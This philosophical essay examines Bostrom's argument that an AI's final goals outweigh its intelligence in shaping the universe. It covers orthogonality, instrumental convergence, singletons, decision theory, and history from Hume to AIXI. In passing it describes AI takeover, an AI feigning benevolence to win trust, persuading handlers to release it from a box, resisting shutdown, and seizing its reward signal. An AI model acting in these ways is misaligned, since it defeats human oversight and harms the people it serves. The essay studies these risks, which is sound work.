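# Do an AI's Values Matter More than Its Intelligence for the Fate of the Universe? Bostrom's Argument and Its Critics

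## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and several later writers have argued that a sufficiently capable artificial intelligence would shape the long-run future to suit its goals, whatever those goals were, and that making it even more intelligent would change comparatively little. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field, including social skills. To illustrate the argument, we can imagine two superintelligences with exactly the same abilities, one with the goal of producing as many paperclips as possible and the other with the goal of bringing about as many flourishing lives as possible.

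The two machines might be hard to tell apart at first, because each would improve its own software and manufacturing and build von Neumann probes, spacecraft that copy themselves from whatever matter they find. But the paperclip machine would turn the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories, using the Earth's people as raw material. The other machine would end disease and ageing, then convert the matter of distant star systems into places where enormous numbers of people live well. A visitor to a galaxy that one of them had reached could easily tell which machine had been there, but would learn very little about how intelligent it was.

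Paperclips stand in for any goal that nobody would choose for the universe. Bostrom also described a failure that comes closer to a good outcome, in which a superintelligence builds a world that people today would call desirable but that has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing.

### Six premises

Written out, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. A superintelligence is possible.
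2. It could have almost any final goal.
3. It would keep that goal.
4. Almost any final goal would give it reason to gather resources.
5. One such agent could gain control without serious rivals.
6. Above some level of ability, more intelligence adds little to what the agent can achieve.

Conclusion: the agent's final goal decides what becomes of the part of the universe it can reach.

This is a reconstruction from several works. Bostrom's 2003 paper already describes an unrivalled first superintelligence (premise 5) and gives a reason for keeping a goal (premise 3). The general claims about goals and resources (premises 2 and 4) come from his paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and premise 6 draws on his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

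Shorter versions of the argument have a different conclusion. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the case to two premises, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. From these they derive an existential risk, meaning a danger to the survival of humanity. That conclusion doesn't need anything like premise 6, because an AI could kill everyone and then never get beyond the solar system. The list here is longer because it has to support a claim about the fate of the universe.

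The premises about possibility, the choice of goal and control concern only what could happen. The conclusion is therefore conditional on a superintelligence gaining control. If one does, its goal decides the outcome. No premise specifies that goal, so the argument is as consistent with a paradise as with a universe of paperclips. Bostrom drew the practical lesson in 2003, when he called the selection of a superintelligence's top-level goal a matter "of the utmost importance".

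### Goals and utility

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. For the paperclip machine, paperclips are the final goal, while iron ore, factories and its own survival are instrumental. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, uses this distinction to explain how a machine might reflect on some of its aims and leave others alone. In this debate, an agent's "values" are its final goals, and the word "wants" need not imply any feeling. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, point out that the case assumes only that the systems are very good at tasks that help in gaining power, not that they are conscious or have humanlike desires.

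A utility function turns a final goal into arithmetic by giving each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. An agent that maximises expected utility takes each outcome an action might have, multiplies its utility by its probability, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* is each possible outcome, P is probability and U is utility. The agent picks the action with the highest total.

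Suppose an agent can get iron for paperclips in two ways. Plan A is to dig up a village of 100 people that sits on iron ore. It has an 80% chance of yielding 1,000 paperclips and destroying every home, and a 20% chance of failing before it yields or harms anything. Plan B is to buy scrap metal, which yields 500 paperclips for certain and leaves the village alone. If utility is the number of paperclips, plan A has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 against 500 for plan B, so the agent digs. If utility is the number of villagers who keep their homes, plan A has an expected utility of 0.2 × 100 = 20 against 100 for plan B, so the agent buys scrap. Both agents assign the same probability to every outcome. Better forecasts would help each agent achieve its goal but need not make their choices more alike.

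Much of premise 2's intuitive appeal comes from this formula, which puts knowledge in one term and values in another. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that classical decision theory assumes this separation, whereas what a living organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. The objection has some force, since a formula with two separate inputs cannot prove that real minds keep them separate. But premise 2 is about which minds could exist, and the way evolution built animals is better evidence about which minds are likely than about which are possible.

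Premise 4 rests on the same arithmetic. Bostrom imagined an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it might still spend resources on repeatedly checking that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the agent has no better use for the resources, even a tiny gain is better than none, so this modest goal still leads to open-ended acquisition of resources.

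The argument relies mostly on examples like this one, because the general claim has proved hard to state precisely. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reports that nobody has yet given a satisfactory general formalisation of the claim for power, or a formal argument for it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds that the step from instrumental convergence to machines that are catastrophically hard to switch off requires substantial extra assumptions. Bostrom also said that an agent without efficient technology may gain too little from expansion to justify the resources it takes, and that competition with agents of similar power complicates the reasoning in ways nobody fully understands. Premise 4 is most plausible for an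 agent that has no rivals and can expand using few resources, which is the case the argument depends on.

### Two senses of intelligence, and the singleton

When Bostrom pairs intelligence with arbitrary goals, he means instrumental intelligence, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) gives the example of a person whose great desire is to count all the blades of grass in the world. A philosopher might call this person irrational, but an economist typically would not, provided that the grass-counter's preferences are consistent and guide his actions. Bostrom's usage is close to the economist's, but adds great skill at getting results.

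General intelligence is broader and covers the full range of human cognitive abilities, which may include stepping back from a goal to ask whether it is worth having. Bostrom's definitions of superintelligence refer to practically every field, so they sound like descriptions of general intelligence. Müller and Cannon think that the argument relies on switching between the two meanings of "intelligence".

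The agent in premise 5 would be what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, called a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain. Besides a single machine, the term also covers a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or even a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another. A world government would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within its reach. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton of some kind. This supports premise 5 less than it might seem to, because a republic whose citizens vote on its aims and change their minds may have no single final goal to which the argument could apply.

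### What "matters more" compares

Intelligence matters at the low end of the scale, since a paperclip maximiser with the abilities of a mouse would barely change the universe. The claim that values matter more than intelligence therefore makes sense only above some threshold of ability. Above that threshold, changing only the agent's goal would alter nearly everything about the outcome, while making it more intelligent would alter the outcome only slightly.

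In *Superintelligence* Bostrom named such a level the "wise-singleton sustainability threshold". The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8* explains that a set of capabilities passes the threshold if a wise singleton that had them could take over much of the accessible universe. "Wise" here means patient and savvy about existential risks, and a singleton by definition has no opponents. The threshold appears to be low enough that human intelligence already passes it. This is plausible because a patient agent with no opponents can spend ten thousand years on an engineering problem that a cleverer agent would solve in a week, and still reach nearly all the same galaxies.

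But the low threshold applies only to an agent that has already beaten its rivals. In a contest between a paperclip maximiser and a benevolent machine, the more intelligent one may well win, and intelligence would then have determined whose values count. Intelligence also affects how well an agent uses the matter it reaches. A more intelligent paperclip maximiser would make more paperclips from each tonne of iron, which is a gain by its own utility function but of no interest to anyone else. The extra intelligence could matter much more to a machine that wants flourishing lives, since working out what makes a life go well may itself be hard.

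The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review of the book that the same summary quotes, doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a supercomputer's relation to a human with a human's relation to a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant's relation to a mouse, since brains grew for a long time before humans appeared without bringing a spectacular gain in power. His doubt counts against premise 5, on which a superintelligence could take control, but not against premise 6, on which extra intelligence already adds little beyond a certain point.

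### Possible, likely, lasting

People who argue about minds and goals often confuse three questions: whether a given mind could have a given goal, whether it is likely to, and whether it would keep that goal.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim behind premise 2, is that most combinations of intelligence and final goal are logically possible. As he noted in 2012, this does not imply that anyone could easily build a superintelligence with some chosen goal. Readers often take the thesis to claim more than it does. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes the claim that unfriendly superintelligence is possible from the claim that there is a substantial chance of it, and both from the much bolder claim that we can infer almost nothing about an agent's motives from its intelligence. The essay's author asked forum readers what the thesis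 implies, and 14 of 16 chose "no relationship or only an extremely weak relationship" between intelligence and goals. Some of them may have taken "no relationship" to mean no strict logical link. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 picked answers about theoretical possibility, though an early comment had probably steered them. These polls are too small to show how common the bolder reading is, but the term is clearly easy to read that way.

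How likely an AI is to have a particular goal depends on who builds it and how. Bales and colleagues, taking up a point from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, observe that human intentions, technical limits and training will probably constrain the goals of future systems, so the enormous range of possible goals may be irrelevant. Bostrom wrote that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. If he was right, simple goals are more likely than human-like values, which is a reason for concern.

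Some pairings of intelligence and goal are possible but short-lived. In Bostrom's example, an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. According to premise 3, most goals are not like this. On Häggström's account, a paperclip maximiser considering whether to care about ecosystems instead would choose whichever option leads to more paperclips, which usually means keeping its current goal. The agent also has to keep its power. Bostrom raised the possibility that a singleton could be permanently stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it block every internal challenge.

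Critics who expect a superintelligence to discover morality and act on it reject premise 2 (almost any final goal). So do those who doubt that goals and abilities can be separated in minds people can actually build. Critics who expect goals to drift or change under reflection reject premise 3 (the goal stays). Müller and Cannon deny that premises 1 and 2 use "intelligence" in the same sense. Sceptics about instrumental convergence question premise 4 (resources), and those who expect many agents to share power reject premise 5 (no serious rivals). Anyone who thinks that greater intelligence would keep opening up new possibilities disagrees with premise 6.

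## Before 2012: how goals came to be treated as separate from intelligence

### Reason and desire

The idea that goals are separate from intelligence is much older than computers. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. In his view, reason works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and discovers facts, especially about causes and effects. Hume gives the example of a merchant adding up an account, who cares about the total because he wants to settle his debts and would not be moved to act on it without some such wish. Knowledge of causes also depends on a desire to move us, so knowing that fire burns keeps your hand out of it only because you dislike pain.

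Hume also denied that reason can oppose a desire, or "passion" as he called it. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way. He thought that anger, like being thirsty or being over five feet tall, represents nothing, so reason cannot correct it. He allowed that we may loosely call a desire unreasonable if it depends on a false belief (I want the fruit because I wrongly think it is delicious) or if it leads someone to choose means that won't work. Otherwise, he thought, no preference is contrary to reason, not even preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

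That example comes close to premise 2, since it describes someone who would give up the world for something trivial without making any error of reasoning. But Hume was writing about people, and he thought that people have broadly similar passions, including a sympathy through which they feel one another's pleasure and pain. He therefore had little reason to expect anyone to have the preference in his example. A machine would not inherit human sympathy, so his view has more alarming consequences for machines than for people. Immanuel Kant disagreed with Hume and held that reason by itself can motivate action. David Chalmers contrasted the two views in his 2010 discussion of superintelligence.

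Two centuries after Hume, decision theory gave the split between belief and desire a mathematical form. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent choosing between lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. In the version that textbooks now use, the agent's preferences must meet four conditions:

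- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A.

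The theorem is that such an agent behaves as if it had a utility function U and always chose the lottery with the highest expected utility. We can find U by asking the agent questions. Suppose someone ranks a week in Rome above a week at home, and a week at home above a week in hospital. We give Rome a utility of 1 and hospital a utility of 0, and offer her a choice between a week at home for certain and a gamble between Rome and hospital. If she is indifferent when the gamble gives a 95% chance of Rome, home has a utility of 0.95.

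Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to recover both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its choices, as long as the choices are consistent enough. In his theory, probabilities measure the agent's own beliefs and utilities measure its desires.

None of the four conditions depends on what the outcomes are. If an agent with utility function U satisfies them, then an agent with all the opposite preferences also satisfies them, with utility function −U. So if a saint's preferences are rational in this sense, the exact opposite preferences are too. This makes Hume's point about the scratched finger more precise, but it shows only that such preferences are consistent, not that a mind could have them.

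### Machines that outstrip their makers

In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing warned that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). He added that even if we could keep such machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments, we would feel greatly humbled as a species. He expected them to outstrip "our feeble powers" soon after machine thinking had begun, and thought that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". *Mocking AI Panic* (2015) recounts that he considered all this remote, though "not astronomically remote", and likely to come within a thousand years if it came at all.

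Turing suggested where a machine's wants might come from, though he did not describe what machines would do once in control. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, he proposed giving the machine two keys for a teacher to press, one representing pleasure and the other pain. Over time the machine would come to treat whatever had regularly accompanied pleasure as desirable. Two machines that learned equally quickly could therefore end up wanting different things if they had different teachers.

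I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. He wrote that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

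Good's better-known paper of 1965 defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, quote his argument that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. Good concludes that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". An article in Gizmodo points out that writers who quote this passage often omit the proviso. They also tend to omit the paper's opening sentence, in which Good claims that human survival depends on building such a machine early. According to the longer extract in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, Good found it curious that people outside science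 fiction so seldom made the point about docility.

The word "docile" could describe very different machines. One might want to help people, another might have no aims of its own, and a third might want something else but lack the means to resist. Only the machine that wants to help is safe to make more powerful. Good's proviso also relies on the machine to tell people how to control it, so it would have to be docile before they had the instructions. Each better machine it designed would have to be docile too. Good had been more explicit in 1959, naming an aim for the machines, but he did not explain why a machine far cleverer than its designers would keep it.

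Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, was less confident in 1984. He warned that the slightest carelessness in designing programs that make themselves more and more powerful could lead them to put their goals ahead of ours. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) reprints the passage.

### From trusting a superintelligence to choosing its goal

In the 1990s, Eliezer Yudkowsky believed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out the right goals by itself, so nobody would need to worry about giving it any. He later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, and in 2008 he wrote a series of blog posts about how he had gone wrong. In them he refers to his younger selves by year, as "Eliezer1997" or "Eliezer2001".

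One of the posts, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructs an argument he had made for building a superintelligence as a matter of moral duty. He did not know whether life had any meaning. But if it had none, every outcome would have a utility of zero. With *p* as the probability that life has meaning, the calculation looks like this:

EU(build) = p × U(build, if life has meaning) + (1 − p) × 0

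The last term is zero for every action, so it cannot affect which action is best. Yudkowsky concluded that he could always act as if life had a meaning. Humans had failed to agree on what that meaning was, so he thought they should build a superintelligence that could find out.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that some things really do matter but a mind can be extremely intelligent without caring about them. In that case, building a superintelligence without choosing its goal might destroy everything of value, so the corresponding term is very far from zero. Another post, *That Tiny Note of Discord*, identifies the mistake as assuming that whatever is right must come with an argument that would persuade every possible mind.

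Yudkowsky changed his mind slowly. Around 2000 he began working on how to give an AI a morality, at first as a contingency plan in case life turned out to have no meaning. His post *My Naturalistic Awakening* describes the Yudkowsky of 2001 as "fighting a rearguard action against the truth", finding new justifications for the same plan each time someone challenged it. According to a summary in the series *Rerunning the Sequences*, he finally saw his mistakes when he imagined an optimisation process. In *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, Yudkowsky and Ruby place the final break in 2003.

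An optimisation process is anything that steers the world towards a narrow range of outcomes. Natural selection, for example, has produced eyes and wings, and also venom and parasites, whether or not the results are good. If we think of an AI as something very effective at hitting a target, its effectiveness gives us no reason to expect the target to be good. The word "intelligence" obscures this. Muehlhauser and Helm, who define machine intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments, report that people overwhelmingly associate the ordinary word with good qualities, and so expect a more intelligent being to be better in other ways too. They give the example of the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall, who suggested that machines may be more moral than we are and cited as partial evidence that people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes. They reply that this correlation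 may come from the way human brains and societies work, which a machine need not share.

The change of definition helps with that confusion, but part of the argument's conclusion then follows from the definition alone. Anyone who means general intelligence will want a further reason to believe that a machine able to question its goal would still keep it.

### Bostrom's paper of 2003

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* is the work writers usually cite for the paperclip example. In the paper, the example first appears in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from earlier technologies, under the point that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. Bostrom introduces it alongside a much more appealing machine, whose overriding goal is to serve humanity and which has no wish to free itself. We may expect an intelligent servant to rebel, because people rarely make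 willing slaves, and a genius to find paperclips boring, but both expectations attribute human psychology to a machine. Bostrom offers little argument that the paperclip machine could exist. He says that it seems "perfectly possible" and relies on the reader to agree.

Later in the paper, Bostrom asks how such a dangerous machine might come about, even if nobody wants a world of paperclips. A well-meaning team could make a serious mistake in designing the goal system. Or the developers could deliberately build a superintelligence that serves only themselves or whoever commissioned it. Bostrom thought that at least all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should have a significant share of the benefits. He didn't think the exact shares were very important, because if the benefits were vast enough, even a tiny share would guarantee a very long and very good life.

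Bostrom also conceded that, insofar as people settle ethical questions by thinking, a superintelligence would be better at ethics than we are, which seems at first to undermine the paper's warning. If moral questions have correct answers that reasoning and evidence can reach, a superintelligence would answer them more accurately than we do. He hoped people could use this ability. Instead of writing out a complete account of what is good, they could ask the machine to estimate how they would judge different outcomes if they had better memories, more intelligence and a very long time to think. It could also help them work out what they meant by a request, which would reduce the risk from careless wording.

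But none of this is useful unless the machine is motivated to help, and Bostrom held that it would be up to the designers to specify its original motivations. A paperclip maximiser might understand ethics better than any philosopher and use that understanding only to predict who would try to shut down its factories. This is Hume's distinction between reason and the passions again, with the superintelligence as the expert reasoner and the designers as the source of its passions. Anyone who thinks that truly understanding a moral truth brings some motivation to act on it will object, and Bostrom does not answer that objection in the paper.

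The designers' choice would also be hard to undo. Bostrom thought a friendly machine would stay friendly because someone who tries to turn himself into a person who wants to hurt you is not really your friend. An agent judges any change of goal by the goal it already has, so by the same reasoning a machine with the paperclip goal would keep it. Bostrom also did not expect confinement to give people a second chance, since a machine that could communicate only by text might persuade its handlers to release it. As preliminary evidence, he cited Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiment, in which Yudkowsky played the confined AI.

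Bostrom said the reasoning about keeping goals applies only to machines with a definite, explicit goal structure and one clearly identifiable top goal. Humans, with their competing drives and ideals, may not have a top goal. He considered this a good reason to build a superintelligence with an explicit top goal, but he did not predict that every AI would have one.

### Could intelligence bring benevolence?

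Seven years later, Fox and Shulman (2010) examined the hope that Yudkowsky had given up. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, they considered three ways in which greater intelligence might make a machine treat people well. The machine might help people because doing so benefits it, acquire a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judged each of these insufficient, or unlikely to happen unless people deliberately designed the machine for it.

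Humans often benefit from helping each other. *Benevolence*, an encyclopedia entry by JoshuaFox on the forum LessWrong, gives some of the reasons people cooperate: they expect something in return, they want a good reputation, and society punishes those who misbehave. These reasons depend on people having roughly equal power. A machine far more intelligent than everyone around it would have little to gain from human rewards or fear from human punishments.

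In a talk on the subject, Fox used horses as an example because they have hardly any power to reward or punish their owners. Lincoln Cannon (not the Cannon who wrote with Müller) objected in his response, *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010), that the animal rights movement is becoming more influential. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the powerful never treat the weak well, but people who campaign for horses mostly do so because they already care about animals, not because they expect something from the horses in return. The movement shows what creatures with human sympathies may do when they are able to, but the question at issue is whether a machine would have any such sympathies.

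The hope that an AI would develop a lasting benevolent disposition starts from the fact that people want partners they can trust. If others can see your motives, the surest way to seem trustworthy is to be trustworthy. A young AI that still needed human cooperation might therefore become benevolent and remain so after it had grown powerful. This works only if people can tell real benevolence from an imitation, because an AI that could fool them could win their trust without becoming benevolent.

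A machine might still come to value human welfare for its own sake. The *Benevolence* entry compares this to a moral shift described by Kant, in which a person who was good for selfish reasons learns to value goodness itself. The entry describes such a shift as unlikely in a sufficiently powerful AI, because an agent that changes its goal is generally less likely to achieve the original one. Bostrom had made the same point, as had Steve Omohundro in his 2008 paper on the basic "drives" of AI systems.

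Cannon called this a weak position. Human minds, and even existing computer programs, contain competing goals whose influence changes with the context, and he doubted that an inflexible mind would count as superintelligent. He has a point about the design of minds, and Bostrom had already restricted his reasoning to machines with a single explicit goal. However, a machine's ability to change its goals doesn't ensure that they will improve. Cannon thought that evolutionary pressures had made humans more benevolent and might do the same for a superintelligence. But those pressures acted on creatures that needed one another, which may not be true of a superintelligence.

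Cannon also asked whether a machine could succeed at chess, war or making money if it destroyed the conditions those pursuits depend on. It probably could not, but a clever machine would notice this and preserve whatever its goal required. For chess, that might be a board and a second computer, with no people. Despite these disagreements, he accepted Fox's practical conclusion that people should engineer benevolence into a superintelligence rather than wait for it to emerge.

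### What was still missing in 2011

Muehlhauser and Helm cite a series of warnings, from Bill Joy in 2000 to Chalmers in 2010, that a superintelligence could be disastrous if its goals differed from ours. The weak point was whether its goals would differ. Fox and Shulman had given reasons to doubt three ways in which intelligence might lead to benevolence, but there might be a fourth they had not considered. Bostrom's paperclip machine was an example of one strange goal, which doesn't show how many other goals a superintelligence could have.

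Not every mind can have every goal. A pocket calculator cannot aim to compose a symphony, because it has no way to represent one. A defensible general thesis about intelligence and goals would have to define intelligence, allow for exceptions like this, and specify whether it concerned minds that are possible in principle or those that engineers are likely to build.

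## 2012 to 2013: the orthogonality thesis stated and defended

### Bostrom's thesis and its exceptions

In 2012 Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent at almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. The name comes from a graph with two axes at right angles, one for intelligence and one for motivation. According to the thesis, nearly every point on the graph represents a possible agent. The graph is only a loose picture, because goals have no natural order. For example, nothing determines whether counting sand belongs further along the axis than making paperclips.

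Bostrom began by arguing that the variety we see in people is a poor guide to how much motives can vary. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had vastly different personalities, but their brains would look almost the same under a microscope, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. An intelligent alien would have evolved, so it might care about food, injury or its offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake.

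Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online article that Yudkowsky edited, turns this into a counting argument. If a mind's design takes a million bits to write down, there are 2^1,000,000 possible designs, and a claim that no mind has a certain property has that many chances to be false. The article concedes that the argument is crude, because it would equally suggest that there are brilliant minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. One commenter compared it to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are infinitely many whole numbers, when in fact none does. The number of possible designs is a reason to distrust confident claims about all minds, but it cannot show that a mind with a particular goal is possible.

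Bostrom allowed for exceptions to the thesis. A very unintelligent system may be unable to have very complex motives because it could not store them. An agent "has" a goal only if the goal is connected to the way it makes decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. A robot with the words "protect the rainforest" in a file that none of its software opens does not have that goal. A mind that urgently wants to be stupid is a different kind of exception, because it could exist but probably wouldn't stay intelligent.

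Lincoln Cannon, in *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), noticed that Bostrom called these constraints "weak" in 2012 but dropped the word in his book two years later. Cannon thought they were strong enough to defeat the thesis, because there are countless goals that any given agent cannot understand and countless others that undermine themselves. He is right that much of the graph is empty if we count every imaginable goal. But limits on memory mostly rule out complex goals in unintelligent agents, and the worry about superintelligence concerns simple goals in very intelligent ones. Cannon also accepted that final goals could vary far more than our experience of humans and animals suggests.

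### Why "intelligence" and not "rationality"

Many philosophers think that a fully rational person must have sensible aims as well as effective ways of pursuing them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a man who cares normally about his future pains and pleasures, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, although when Tuesday comes he minds the agony as much as anyone would.

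Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. If this man needed an operation, he might compare surgeons, find one who charges less because she uses no anaesthetic, and book her for a Tuesday. He could predict exactly how much it would hurt and plan the rest of his week perfectly. Parfit thought that such a preference was irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, because he needed only the weaker point that the man is not necessarily unintelligent. He used "intelligence" in the instrumental sense because he wanted to know what powerful systems would do. The Arbital article defends the choice in the same way. A machine that can build Dyson spheres, structures that capture the energy of a whole star, is just as powerful if we refuse to call it intelligent.

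Critics have replied that this begs the question, because if we define intelligence as skill at reaching ends, whatever those ends are, it may seem trivial that intelligence can serve any end. But the thesis could still be false under this definition. Suppose an agent could go on wanting paperclips only if some defect stopped it from noticing how pointless they are, and the same defect made it a worse planner. Then no paperclip maximiser could plan as well as an agent with a better goal. Yudkowsky's article discusses this possibility and treats the thesis as something that has to be true in practice, not by definition.

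Critics have also pointed out that it is hard to imagine reasoning about means without some desire. That may be true, but it implies only that an intelligent agent needs some goal, not any particular one.

### If Hume was wrong

Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire would strongly support Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Because many philosophers reject that view, Bostrom offered three ways the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong.

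An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs move it to do. Suppose a paperclip machine comes to believe that killing is wrong, and this belief alone makes it somewhat reluctant to kill. If its desire for paperclips is a hundred times stronger, it will still kill to make them. This is not far-fetched, since people often do what they believe is wrong. The argument won't persuade anyone who thinks that truly grasping a moral truth outweighs every other desire, but that is a much stronger claim than saying moral beliefs motivate an agent to some degree. The desire also might not last if the agent became more intelligent. If a treatment made a drug addict far more intelligent, we couldn't assume that the craving would stay the same.

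Alternatively, great intelligence might not require the motivating beliefs. An agent could be superb at engineering and strategy but lack a faculty needed to understand moral facts fully, much as a colour-blind physicist can know all about wavelengths without seeing red. This is harder to accept for a superintelligence, which by Bostrom's definition far exceeds us in practically every field, than for a machine with narrow skills. Bostrom replied that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational in every domain. If so, a superintelligence could have a blind spot about morality, but this leaves open what one without the blind spot would do.

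Finally, Bostrom suggested that a machine might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs or desires, in which case a theory about what beliefs do would not apply to it. But he added the condition that such a machine could be built to pursue any final goal, which is almost the orthogonality thesis itself. A machine that plans also has to predict, and its predictions would look a lot like beliefs.

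The reply that appeals to an overriding desire is the most convincing of these. But the replies show only that someone can reject Hume's theory of motivation and still accept the orthogonality thesis. They don't settle the later dispute over whether a superintelligence would discover morality and act on it. Anyone who doubted that highly intelligent agents could have strange goals would want to see an example.

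### Armstrong's restricted thesis

Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to defend the orthogonality thesis in his 2013 paper *General Purpose Intelligence*. He conceded at the outset that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". An agent that wants to impress people who admire inefficiency has a reason not to be efficient. And no agent can intelligently pursue a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or one that takes twenty years to identify.

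Armstrong defended a restricted version of the thesis, which says that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. Leaving out lower levels of intelligence does not weaken his argument, since it is always possible to make an agent less intelligent. He argued that such agents can exist, that people who could build human-level AI could give it a very wide range of goals, and that the same is true of superintelligence. His main example for the first claim was AIXI, a mathematical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000.

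### The Legg-Hutter measure and AIXI

To call AIXI intelligent, we need a way to measure intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), starting from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for each correct guess. A good player guesses one head every time, unless the results suggest that the coins are biased.

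They then combine the agent's results in every environment into one score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it is useless in every environment except chess.

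AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives its rule for choosing an action in one line. With the range of each maximum and sum in brackets after it, the rule is:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖ, rₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘ, rₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that might be the true environment, and ℓ(q) is its length. AIXI considers only programs that fit everything it has observed so far, and gives shorter ones more weight. The square brackets contain the total reward from the present step, k, to AIXI's last step, m. The alternating sums and maxima represent its planning. AIXI averages over what it might observe after each action, assuming that it will then choose the best next action, and so on until step m.

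AIXI's formula doesn't refer to paperclips or people. AIXI will learn to make paperclips if it is rewarded for making them, and to look for cures if it is rewarded for curing diseases, using the same rule for choosing actions in both cases. Researchers have seen this on a small scale with a simplified version of AIXI, which learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a basic form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

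Strictly speaking, though, AIXI always has the same final goal, which is reward. Legg and Hutter compare it to an animal in training, which wants treats and learns whatever trick earns them. AIXI would make paperclips only while that was the best way to get reward, and would have no reason to make them if it could seize control of the reward signal. A related limitation of Legg and Hutter's measure is that it would give a low score to a machine that cared about paperclips for their own sake and ignored the reward signal, however cleverly it made them.

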